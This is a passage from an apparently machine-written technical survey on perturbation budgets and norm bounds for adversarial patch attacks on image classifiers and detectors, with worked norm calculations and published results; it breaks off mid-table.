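# Perturbation budgets and norm bounds for adversarial patch attacks

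## Adversarial patches and the idea of a perturbation budget

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image altered to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. The patch can be a block of pixels in a digital file or a printed sticker that a camera records with the rest of the scene. Researchers who study such attacks have to specify how much the attacker may change. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a model that answered "dog" would be right. This limit is called the perturbation budget, where the perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original.

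### Images, models and adversarial examples

A digital image is an array of numbers. A greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide contains h × w numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image contains three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that values lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, a common input size for models trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, contains 268,203 numbers.

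A classifier takes such an array and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list; the label with the highest probability is its prediction. An object detector returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Attackers try to change the label a classifier predicts, but with a detector they may try to make the box around a person disappear.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial example: any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly changed copy of an image that the model had handled correctly. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) gives a narrow definition that requires the model's label to change,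 a human annotator's label to stay the same, and the two images to be close together in the space of features that the human uses. Researchers can't compute this distance directly, so they use proxies for it.

### Threat models

A threat model defines what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could prove the defence wrong. The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the model must output one chosen label. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's internal parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works,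 as cryptographers do, and testing it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with that knowledge. The perturbation budget describes the attacker's capabilities, meaning what the attacker may change.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes an attacker who wears a patch to evade a surveillance system's person detector at whatever distance and angle the camera captures. The attacker has full access to one detector while making the patch, but the patch should also work on detectors the attacker has never examined.

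Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of tested images on which the attack achieves its goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that these rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models.

### Four ways to measure a change

Let δ (delta) stand for the perturbation, the altered image minus the original, with one entry per pixel value. Take a grey image of just four pixels and let δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The four usual measures, or norms, are these:

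- L0, written ‖δ‖₀, is the number of pixels that change. Here it is 2.
- L1, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|, is the sum of the absolute changes. Here it is 0.7.
- L2, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), is the ordinary Euclidean length. Here it is 0.5.
- L-infinity, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest single change. Here it is 0.4.

Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so L0 needs a convention for counting changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three values differs. The letter ε (epsilon) denotes the bound on a norm, often written as a fraction of 255. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 lets each stored value change by up to 8 steps.

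A bound on one norm only loosely constrains the others, so the same L1 budget can permit large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, held the L1 budget of three attacks fixed and capped how much any single value could change. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and data set, attacks capped at 32/255 or tighter kept a median of 97% of their original success, while the median largest change fell by 80%.

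Small L-infinity bounds became the standard budget because they serve as a proxy for changes a person would not notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every change to the input is smaller than that. They also explained why very small changes can still alter the output. In a linear model with n inputs, pushing each input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × n × the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. With ε = 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

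Norm bounds remained the convention. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses 186 defended models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which had scored 166 of them against L-infinity bounds of 8/255 or 4/255 and the other 20 against an L2 bound.

Norm distance is a weak proxy for perception, as Gilmer and colleagues argued. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change in any of these norms. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can look almost untouched or badly damaged. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm bounds match real threats poorly but value their precision. They argue that a model that fails under a norm bound will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, but that success under the bound does not imply success against those attackers. They also hold that if a defence claims to withstand L2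 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that beats it with L-infinity changes below 0.1 is useful but does not refute the claim.

### Gradient attacks, projection and adversarial training

Most white-box attacks use the model's gradient. A loss function scores the model's output with one number that rises as the answer gets worse, and the gradient shows which way to change each pixel value to increase that number. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(gradient), which moves each value up or down by ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) replaced the single step with many small ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes many small steps, but starts from a random point within the bound. It has been the standard iterative attack since Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to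 Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

Repeated steps soon exceed the budget, so after each one the attack projects the result, replacing it with the nearest image the budget permits. For L-infinity, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value. If a pixel started at 0.50 and ε is 8/255 (about 0.031), a value of 0.56 becomes 0.531. For L2, the attack scales down the whole perturbation until its length is ε. For L1, it shrinks every change by the same amount, just enough for the total to fit the budget, and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the image to be valid.

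PGD is a fixed-budget attack, meaning it looks for the most damaging perturbation within a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks, such as those of Carlini and Wagner, search for the smallest perturbation that causes the error. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that the usual scores for the two can't be compared directly, since papers report a success rate at one ε for fixed-budget attacks and a mean or median perturbation size for minimum-norm attacks. Plotting success rate against a range of ε makes the two comparable. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) plotted such curves in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and found that which of two defences looked more robust could depend on the budget.

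Adversarial training defends a model by training it on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as choosing the model's parameters to minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the worst that any permitted perturbation can cause. In practice the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD, then updates the model on the attacked images with their correct labels. Their model reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% on that data set at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, 5.9 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model. The training and these results under attack cover only the set of perturbations that the trainer chose beforehand, and a small L-infinity bound excludes nearly everything an attacker could do with a sticker.

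### Replacing part of the image

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their attacker overwrites one part of the picture and leaves the rest alone. They did this because many machine-learning systems run with no person checking each input, so an attacker may have little need to hide, and people who do notice a garish sticker may take it for art. A year later Gilmer, who had co-written the patch paper, and other colleagues looked for a real product or service in which the altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. They were sceptical of sticker attacks too, because someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

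The usual formula for a patched image is

altered image = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where x is the original image, p holds the content of the patch, and m is the patch mask, an array of zeros and ones marking which pixels the attacker may change. The multiplication runs entry by entry. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives; where m is 1 the first term vanishes and the patch pixel takes its place. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used this form for a 42 × 42 square on a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the pixels. In one version of the attack they clipped the patch to the range 0 to 1 after every step, and in another they let its values run outside the range of any real picture.

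Subtracting x from the formula gives the perturbation, m·(p − x). Its size therefore depends on both the patch and the part of the image it covers. A white sticker changes the image a great deal on asphalt but very little on snow.

Brown and colleagues wanted one patch that would work in any scene. At each training step they drew random images, pasted the current patch into each at a random place after a random rotation and change of scale, and used the gradient to raise the probability of the target label. They chose the patch p that maximises the average of log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t)), where A is the operation that pastes p into image x, l is the location and t is the transformation. Because the average runs over many backgrounds, the patch cannot depend on any one of them. An attacker can make it without knowing which image it will end up in, and share the file for others to print.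 In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. To work across scenes, a universal patch has to be much larger than a change made for one known image and position.

Why the patch works is less settled. Brown and colleagues thought that a classifier trained to give one label per picture learns to pick out the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this idea on their own patches by computing which pixel changes would restore the right label. Many of those changes were outside the patch, and in some images hardly any were in it.

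An attacker who knows the image can use masked PGD, which applies the ordinary PGD update inside the patch and leaves every other pixel unchanged. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) formulates the attack this way and extends it to object detectors by taking the gradient of the detector's loss. The bound ε still applies inside the patch, but *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) notes that ε = 1 effectively removes it when pixel values range from 0 to 1. With that setting and patches covering 2% of the image, Xu and colleagues cut an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 81.62% to 14.35%. A variant that tunes its own step size cut it to 9.40% with a strength of only 0.3. The smaller budget did more damage because the search was better, so an attack's success rate depends on the algorithm as well as the budget.

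Confining an attack to one region makes it much weaker if the pixel changes there are also bounded. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) added noise to the masked pixels instead of replacing them, with ε = 0.02. PGD succeeded on all their images when it could change the whole picture, but on only 36% when it was confined to a central quarter. The study used only 50 images and one model, but a quarter of the picture is a far larger area than Xu and colleagues needed.

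### What a patch budget can limit

Area is the most common limit on a patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) allows one square patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, or 5 × 5 pixels on a 32 × 32 image. A fixed share of the frame makes less sense for detectors, because people appear at different sizes. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the side of the patch to a constant times the diagonal of the person's bounding box.

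Threat models also differ in where they allow the patch. *CertMask* (2025) lets the attacker put it anywhere but assumes that the defender knows its size, whereas Karmon and colleagues kept their patch off the main object. A threat model can also limit how much the pixels inside the patch change, but *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) lets the attacker alter a restricted region by any amount.

How noticeable a patch is to people depends partly on how much it changes the pixels and partly on its surroundings. *IAP* (2025) considers perceptibility both when placing the patch and when computing its content. Brown and colleagues disguised some patches by keeping them within ε of a starting design. This bound keeps the patch similar to that design, but the patch can still differ in every pixel from whatever it covers.

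## How a patch's area and strength translate into pixel norms

A patch budget usually sets an area and sometimes a limit on how much each pixel's value may change, whereas most robustness results for whole-image noise use a norm bound. Converting between the two takes a little algebra and shows that a patch can be a much smaller change than faint noise in one norm and a much larger change in another.

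### The norms of a uniform patch

Take a colour image with n pixels, and so 3n values between 0 and 1. A patch covers k of the pixels and moves all three colour values of each one by the same amount a, up or down. The perturbation then has 3k entries of size a and zeros everywhere else. Its norms, with L0 counted in pixels, are:

- L0 = k
- L1 = 3k·a
- L2 = √(3k·a²) = a·√(3k)
- L-infinity = a

Whole-image noise that changes every value by b is the same case with k = n, so its L2 norm is b·√(3n). Real patches change some values more than others, but if a is the largest change, the formulas still give upper bounds on the norms of a k-pixel patch.

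A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. One attack changes every value by 8/255, about 0.031. Another changes each value by 0.5, but only inside a 40 × 40 patch, which covers 1,600 pixels, or 3.2% of the image. Half the brightness range is the largest shift that every value can make in at least one direction, because values above 0.5 can decrease by that much and values below 0.5 can increase by that much.

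| Norm | Whole image, shift 8/255 | 40 × 40 patch, shift 0.5 | Patch relative to whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 50,176 | 1,600 | 0.03 times |
| L1 | 4,722 | 2,400 | 0.5 times |
| L2 | 12.2 | 34.6 | 2.8 times |
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 0.5 | 16 times |

The patch is smaller in L0 and L1 and larger in L2 and L-infinity. It is therefore the weaker of the two attacks when ranked by L1 and nearly three times stronger when ranked by L2, and both rankings are valid.

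### How far a patch can move at equal norm

A patch that shifts every channel of its k pixels by a has the same L2 norm as noise that shifts every channel of all n image pixels by b when a·√(3k) = b·√(3n), so a = b·√(n/k). For a square patch on a square image, √(n/k) is the ratio of their sides. With sides of 40 and 224 pixels, the ratio is 5.6, so the patch matches whole-image noise of 8/255 in L2 when it shifts by 5.6 × 8/255 = 44.8/255. Halving the side of the patch doubles the shift that the same L2 budget permits. A 7 × 7 patch can take any pixel values and stay within an L2 norm of 12.2.

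L1 is more permissive. Matching the L1 norm gives a = b·n/k, or about 251/255, which is nearly the whole range from black to white. This is one reason some budgets combine a global L1 limit with per-pixel limits. For L-infinity, the patch's area has no effect and a = b.

The same calculation works for any Lp norm with p of 1 or more. The Lp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so the matching shift is b·(n/k)^(1/p). With a shift of 0.5, the patch in the example has the smaller Lp norm of the two attacks when p is below about 1.24, and the larger when p is above that.

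In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared attacks with p between 1 and 2 on nine image classifiers and four data sets. The same ε permits different perturbations in each norm, so for each norm they chose the ε that cut a model's accuracy to a third of its usual value. The attacks compared are therefore equally damaging, but each ε applies only to one model and one data set. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentrating the perturbation in few pixels and making it vary smoothly.

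Duhme and colleagues also object to L0 as a measure of concentration, because it counts a pixel that moves by 1/255 the same as one that goes from black to white. One of their alternatives, the Hoyer measure, uses the ratio of L1 to L2. It is 0 when all values change equally and 1 when only one value changes. In the worked example it is 0 for the whole-image noise and 0.82 for the patch. For a uniform patch the ratio of L1 to L2 is √(3k), so the strength a cancels and a barely visible patch scores the same as a glaring one of the same size. Squaring the ratio also gives roughly the number of values that changed. Here, (2,400/34.6)² is about 4,800, or three values for each of 1,600 pixels.

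The whole-image column in the table assumes that every value changes by the full 8/255, but real attacks often change values by less. According to *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021), PGD typically produces a root-mean-square change of about 7 under a bound of 16, both on the 0–255 scale. At that ratio, the whole-image L2 norm in the example would fall from 12.2 to 5.3, and the matching patch shift from 44.8/255 to about 20/255. The paper recommends reporting L2 alongside L-infinity for this reason.

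### Attacks confined to a region

*Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of how the norms change when an attack perturbs only part of an image. The researchers ran an iterative attack for 250 steps, moving each value by about 1/255 per step, and multiplied every step by a mask. The masks selected a square in the centre, a frame around the edge, or random pixels, each at three sizes covering roughly 17%, 28% and 45% of a 224 × 224 image. The researchers set no norm bound and measured the norms afterwards. They made each attack on one of three classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and tested it on another. Of the whole-image attacks that fooled the second classifier, 76% on average still did so when confined to a region.

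Confining the attack to a centre square almost guarantees a lower L0. With the smallest square, 90 pixels on a side, L0 fell from between 83% and 94% of the pixels to about 15%. For this square, mean L2 also fell in all six pairings of models, while mean L-infinity rose. For attacks made on AlexNet and tested on VGG-16, for example, mean L2 fell from 7.35 to 6.55 and mean L-infinity rose from 0.07 to 0.15. The algebra above predicts roughly this rise in L-infinity. The side ratio is 224/90, or about 2.5, and the slightly lower L2 norm reduces the expected growth in per-pixel change to a factor of 2.2. L-infinity rose more steeply than predicted in the two pairings where the whole-image attack's L-infinity change was only 0.02.

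These are averages, and 43% of the individual regional examples had a lower L-infinity norm than their whole-image counterparts. Location also mattered. With the narrowest frame or the smallest set of random pixels, mean L2 rose in four of the six pairings and fell in the two where AlexNet was the model under test. The regional averages also exclude images on which the confined attack no longer worked. Those were probably the harder images, so the averages may make the attack look better than it is.

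Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that regional attacks might undermine defences that claim robustness under a norm bound, "certified or not". This doesn't follow for certified defences, because a certificate for a given L2 bound covers every perturbation within the bound, including those confined to a square. A lower norm in the regional attack shows that the whole-image attack had not found the smallest perturbation, since a whole-image attack can also leave most of the image unchanged. Regional attacks could therefore undermine defences whose only evidence of robustness is that they survived a whole-image attack.

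A later experiment varied area and strength separately. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, capped the L-infinity change inside a fixed shape and attacked an undefended classifier that correctly classified 83% of ordinary images. The two shapes were a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, slightly more than the 40 × 40 patch, and a circle of 208 pixels. A cap of 8/255 cut accuracy to 2.0% with the letter but only to 44.2% with the circle. Even a cap of 64/255 left accuracy at 8.8% with the circle.

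Applying the formulas to these shapes shows that it is hard to measure strength with a single number. The letter at 8/255 has a maximum L1 norm of 164 and the circle at 64/255 has a maximum of 157, but their maximum L2 norms are 2.3 and 6.3. The letter did more damage despite its smaller L2 and L-infinity budgets. It also did far more damage than Reddy and Gujral's similarly faint central-quarter noise, but Zhong and Liu searched for the best position and combined three attacks of up to 10,000 steps each.

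### What a guarantee in one norm covers

A robustness guarantee for an L-infinity bound of 8/255 covers any patch that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, whatever the patch's size or position. It does not cover a patch that shifts its pixels by 0.5, which is far outside the bound, so the model may withstand that patch or fail.

The same reasoning applies to the other norms. A guarantee for an L2 norm of 12.2 would cover 40 × 40 patches with shifts of up to 44.8/255, and a guarantee for 1,600 changed pixels in L0 would cover every 40 × 40 patch, whatever its content. The L1 and L2 budgets that researchers use are often too small for such guarantees to help. Several of the models that Zhong and Liu tested on CIFAR-10 were adversarially trained with an L2 bound of 0.5. That budget permits a shift of only about 15/255 when spread evenly over a 5 × 5 patch.

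Training against attacks in one norm can improve robustness in another, even without a formal guarantee. Dong and colleagues found that models trained against L-infinity attacks also held up better against L2 attacks. Zhong and Liu tested a harder transfer by letting an attacker change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by any amount. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to zero. Four models trained at an L-infinity bound of 8/255 kept 5.3% to 6.7% accuracy, four trained at an L2 bound of 0.5 kept 4.9% to 14.1%, and two trained at an L1 bound of 12 kept about 17%.

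This order roughly follows how far such an attack exceeds each budget. If 20 pixels shift by 0.5, the L1 norm is 30, or 2.5 times the L1 training budget. The L2 norm is 3.9, nearly eight times the L2 budget, and the L-infinity norm is 16 times its budget. The models also differed in architecture and training data, so the budgets may not explain all of the difference. Even the best model lost most of its accuracy when 2% of the pixels changed.

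### Scattered pixels and contiguous ones

None of the four norms can distinguish a contiguous patch from scattered pixels. If the patch's 1,600 pixels were spread across the image and each kept its shift of 0.5, L0 would still be 1,600 and the other three norms would also stay the same, because each norm is computed from a sum or a maximum over all the entries, regardless of their order.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a patch attack as an L0 attack whose pixels must form one contiguous block. This constraint rules out nearly all the sets of pixels an attacker could otherwise choose. A 40 × 40 square fits into a 224 × 224 image in 185 × 185 = 34,225 positions, whereas the number of ways to choose any 1,600 pixels has more than 3,000 digits.

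A defender can exploit the difference. Levine and Feizi start from a method that classifies many copies of an image, each with all but some of its pixels blanked out, and then takes a vote. The attacker can influence only copies that show at least one attacked pixel. If these copies make up a share Δ of the total, a label with more than 50% + Δ of the votes is safe. For example, if each copy shows 400 pixels chosen at random, virtually every copy includes part of the 40 × 40 patch, so Δ is almost 1 and no vote is large enough. If the 400 pixels instead form a 20 × 20 block, the block overlaps the patch in (40 + 20 − 1)² = 3,481 of its 50,176 possible positions (blocks may wrap around the edges). Δ is then 6.9%, and 57% of the vote is enough.

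Guarantees of this type cover only very small attacks if they don't assume that the changed pixels are contiguous. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) uses a method that gives the classifier randomly scattered pixels. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, it reports a median guarantee of 8 changed pixels, one fewer than a 3 × 3 patch contains.

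Requiring the changed pixels to be contiguous weakens an attack. Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024) measured this effect in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* by running nearly the same attack with and without the restriction. Their L0 budget counts changed pixels and goes up to 224 on a 224 × 224 image, or 0.45% of the area. The attacker can change single pixels, 2 × 2 patches (56 at the full budget) or 4 × 4 patches (14 at the full budget), with no limit on how much each pixel changes.

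The attack starts with a PGD perturbation of the whole image and trims it in stages. At each stage it draws up to 1,000 random masks of the next smaller size, applies each to the current perturbation and records the model's loss. A pixel's score is the average loss over the masks that include it. The single-pixel version keeps the pixels with the highest scores. The patch version adds up the scores within each possible patch, keeps the patch with the highest total, sets the scores in that patch to zero so that they don't count towards overlapping patches, and repeats. PGD then optimises the remaining perturbation before the next trim. This attack searches for the positions and content of many patches together, whereas earlier patch attacks fixed either the positions or the content in advance, or used a single patch.

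On two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the single-pixel version succeeded on every image when it could change 128 or more pixels. The 2 × 2 patches did somewhat worse, about as well as GreedyFool, the best earlier single-pixel attack in the comparison. The 4 × 4 patches did worse still. The gap between single pixels and patches was much wider on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Nemcovsky and colleagues suggest that larger patches do worse because they leave the attack fewer options.

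A result in *Sparse-PGD* seems to contradict this. Zhong and Liu trained a model against scattered pixel changes on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 61.2% when an attacker could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the attacker was limited to two 10 × 10 patches, which also total 200 pixels. They take this as evidence that adversarial training protects poorly against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

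Two 10 × 10 patches are one way to choose 200 pixels, so the model's true worst-case accuracy against 200-pixel attacks is at most 10.0%. The search over scattered pixels missed the perturbations that the patch search found. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where the model trained against scattered pixels kept 61.7% accuracy under a 20-pixel attack but 46.7% under two 3 × 3 patches, which cover 18 pixels. A certificate for 200 changed pixels would guarantee robustness to two 10 × 10 patches, but surviving an attack with 200 scattered pixels does not.

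### Reporting conventions that spoil comparisons

Even when two papers use the same norm, their numbers may not be comparable. Here are some of the figures that could describe the 40 × 40 patch with its shift of 0.5:

| What the figure measures | Value |
|---|---|
| L0, counting pixels | 1,600 |
| L0, counting colour values | 4,800 |
| L0, as a share of the image's pixels | 0.032 |
| L2, pixel values from 0 to 1 | 34.6 |
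| L2, pixel values from 0 to 255 | 8,833 |
| L2, after the classifier rescales its input | about 172 |
| L2 divided by the square root of the number of values in the image | 0.089 |
| L2 divided by the square root of the number of values in the patch | 0.5 |
| Mean squared change over the image | 0.008 |

Papers define the L0 norm in at least three ways. Zhong and Liu count changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner do too, but relax this rule when they compare their attack with others that count differently. *σ-zero* (2024), an attack that looks for the smallest number of changes, counts changed input features, which in a colour image are the separate colour values. Ozbulak and colleagues divide the number of changed pixels by the total, so their norm never exceeds 1.

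L1, L2 and L-infinity are 255 times larger when pixel values run from 0 to 255 than when they run from 0 to 1, while L0 is the same on both scales. Many classifiers also rescale their input, which is easier to overlook. They subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML-Torch, uses standard deviations of about 0.2. Its code does the rescaling inside the model, so the attack's ε refers to ordinary pixel values. If the attack worked on the rescaled values instead, L1, L2 and L-infinity would be about five times larger for the same picture.

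The L2 norm of a patch is the same whether it is computed over the patch or the whole image, because the rest of the image contributes only zeros. The root-mean-square change depends on which of the two areas one divides by, and in the example the results differ by a factor of 5.6. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 as "the standard Euclidean (root-mean-square) distance", but those are two different quantities. They mean the Euclidean one, because in their example one grey pixel going from full-on to full-off has an L2 norm of 1.

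Dong and colleagues use both plain and normalized L2 norms in one paper. Their CIFAR-10 budget is a plain L2 norm of 1.0. Their ImageNet budget is √0.001, or about 0.032, after the norm is divided by the square root of the number of values. Although the second figure is much smaller, it corresponds to a plain L2 norm of 12.3 on a 224 × 224 image, almost exactly that of the whole-image noise in the worked example. *Foolbox* (2017), another attack library, offered the mean squared change in place of L2. By that measure, the example patch's change is eight times that of the whole-image noise, instead of 2.8 times. The L2 values published for CamoPatch, an attack that makes camouflaged patches, can be compared with those of another attack only if both were calculated the same way.

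A stated budget can also be far larger than the change an attack makes. The SecML-Torch tutorial confines PGD to a strip of 20 × 120 pixels around a car's number plate and sets ε to 0.8, which would permit an L2 norm of 68. But the attack takes only ten steps of 0.01 from the original image, so no value can move by more than 0.1 and the L2 norm cannot exceed 8.5. The classifier recognised the sports car before the attack but misclassified it afterwards.

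## Limiting the area and leaving pixel values free

The most common patch threat model limits only the patch's size. The attacker picks one contiguous region that covers at most a set share of the image, fills it with any valid pixel values and, in many versions, puts it anywhere in the frame. In the patch formula, the ones in the mask m must form a single block of at most k pixels, and each value in p can be anything from 0 to 1. A 40 × 40 patch can then have an L-infinity norm of up to 1 and an L2 norm of up to 69, twice that of the patch in the earlier example.

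### Why this budget suits printed objects

An attacker who sticks a printed square on a wall can change only the area it covers. The square hides the wall, so the wall's colour doesn't restrict the colours the attacker can print. The attacker may also print the square before knowing what it will cover, which makes it hard to apply a limit on how much the square differs from the surface beneath it.

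A printer can't reproduce every pixel value, though, and a camera blurs fine detail, so attacks meant for printing often add terms to the loss to compensate. For example, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) penalises invalid colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Other parts of the threat model, such as the number, shape and size of patches, are conventions that printing doesn't require. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a paper on black-box attacks, treats one patch per image as the standard setting. Its square patches have sides of 20, 40 and 50 pixels, or 0.8%, 3.2% and 5% of the area of a 224 × 224 image, and many studies of classifiers stay between about 1% and 5%. Brown and colleagues' mask allows any shape, and *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) optimises both shape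 and location. Defences that rely on a convention can fail when an attacker ignores it. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), some defences handle irregular shapes much worse than others, often because they locate patches as rectangles. Many certified defences likewise assume a known patch size.

### How success grows with size

Brown and colleagues plotted success against size in the first paper on universal patches. For each size, they pasted a patch into 400 random ImageNet photographs at random places and counted how often the classifier gave the target label. They compared four patches:

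- a white-box patch made for one classifier and tested on it
- a white-box patch made for five classifiers together, with its success averaged over all five
- a black-box patch made for four classifiers and tested on a fifth
- a control, which was an ordinary picture of a toaster

The control is needed because a large enough picture of a toaster would correctly be labeled "toaster". It did far worse than the adversarial patches. The paper shows the success rates only as curves, but Karmon and colleagues say the white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of tests, and a disguised patch about 35%. The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives success rates of around 89% for a single patch and 95% for an ensemble patch at 10% of the image, apparently from the same curves.

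Karmon and colleagues needed much less area when they made each patch for one image and one position. They drew random combinations of image, target label and position near a corner, and optimised a 2% patch for each. The classifier gave the target label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, ranked it first in 91%, and gave some wrong label in 98%. They used the version of the attack that didn't clip pixel values, so the figures overstate what a printable patch of that size could do.

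Later studies also found that larger patches are more effective. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), the attack success rate against a ResNet classifier rose steadily as the patch grew from 8 × 8 to 128 × 128 pixels, and was close to 100% from 64 × 64 upwards.

### Why a universal patch needs more area

A patch made for one image can exploit everything about that image, including the pixels next to the patch and the patch's exact alignment with the classifier's internal grid. Karmon and colleagues found that moving such a patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed on other images unless the researchers moved a margin of the surrounding picture with it.

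A universal patch has the same number of free pixel values but has to work in many settings. A change that raises the target score against one background may lower it against another, and averaging over backgrounds cancels such changes out. The remaining changes have to outweigh the rest of the scene. A larger patch gives the attacker more pixel values to adjust and leaves less of the scene to outweigh.

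*Sparse-RS* gives a rough estimate of how much larger a universal patch needs to be than one made for a single image. Its attacks use only the classifier's output probabilities, and each step randomly changes either the patch's content or its position, keeping changes that help. With 40 × 40 patches made for single images, the Patch-RS attack caused the VGG classifier to output a chosen label 72.7% of the time, using up to 50,000 queries per image. Universal patches from the same attack needed 56% more area (50 × 50) for a similar success rate of 70.8%, using 100,000 queries per patch. Placement also differed, because the attack optimised the position of the single-image patches but tested the universal ones at random positions.

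Brown and colleagues' patches may have needed much of their extra area to meet demands other than working in every scene. Karmon and colleagues also made universal patches, which covered 2% of the image. With pixel values kept in the normal range, these patches produced the target label in 74.1% of tests on unseen images. For these tests, they always put the patch in the bottom right corner, without rotating or resizing it, and used a single classifier. Success also depended heavily on the target label. Patches for "baseball" worked on almost every type of image, while those for "volcano" mostly failed.

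### Place as part of the budget

Two budgets with the same area can differ greatly if one fixes the patch's position and the other lets the attacker choose it. Success at the best position for each image can't be lower than success at a random position, which is an average over positions, because an image counts as fooled if the patch works at any of them.

*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes attacks that use a fixed, meaningful pattern and optimise only its location. Other attacks, including *Sparse-RS*, search for the pattern and its location together. The two are hard to separate because a pattern made at one location often works best near it, as *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) points out.

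Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured the effect of position alone in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. They took two ready-made universal patches, designed to produce the labels "plate" and "guitar", and pasted them into 2,000 ImageNet photographs at three sizes. Positions were two pixels apart in each direction, giving 12,544 per image and 150 million combinations in total. They ran about 110 million of these, leaving out positions where the patch would cross the edge of the picture. The model was an ordinary ResNet-50, and any change from its correct label counted as a success.

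| Patch side (pixels) | Share of image | "Plate", random place | "Plate", best place | "Guitar", random place | "Guitar", best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0% | 39% | 84% | 32% | 94% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 79% | 19% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.2% | not given | 69% | not given | 71% |

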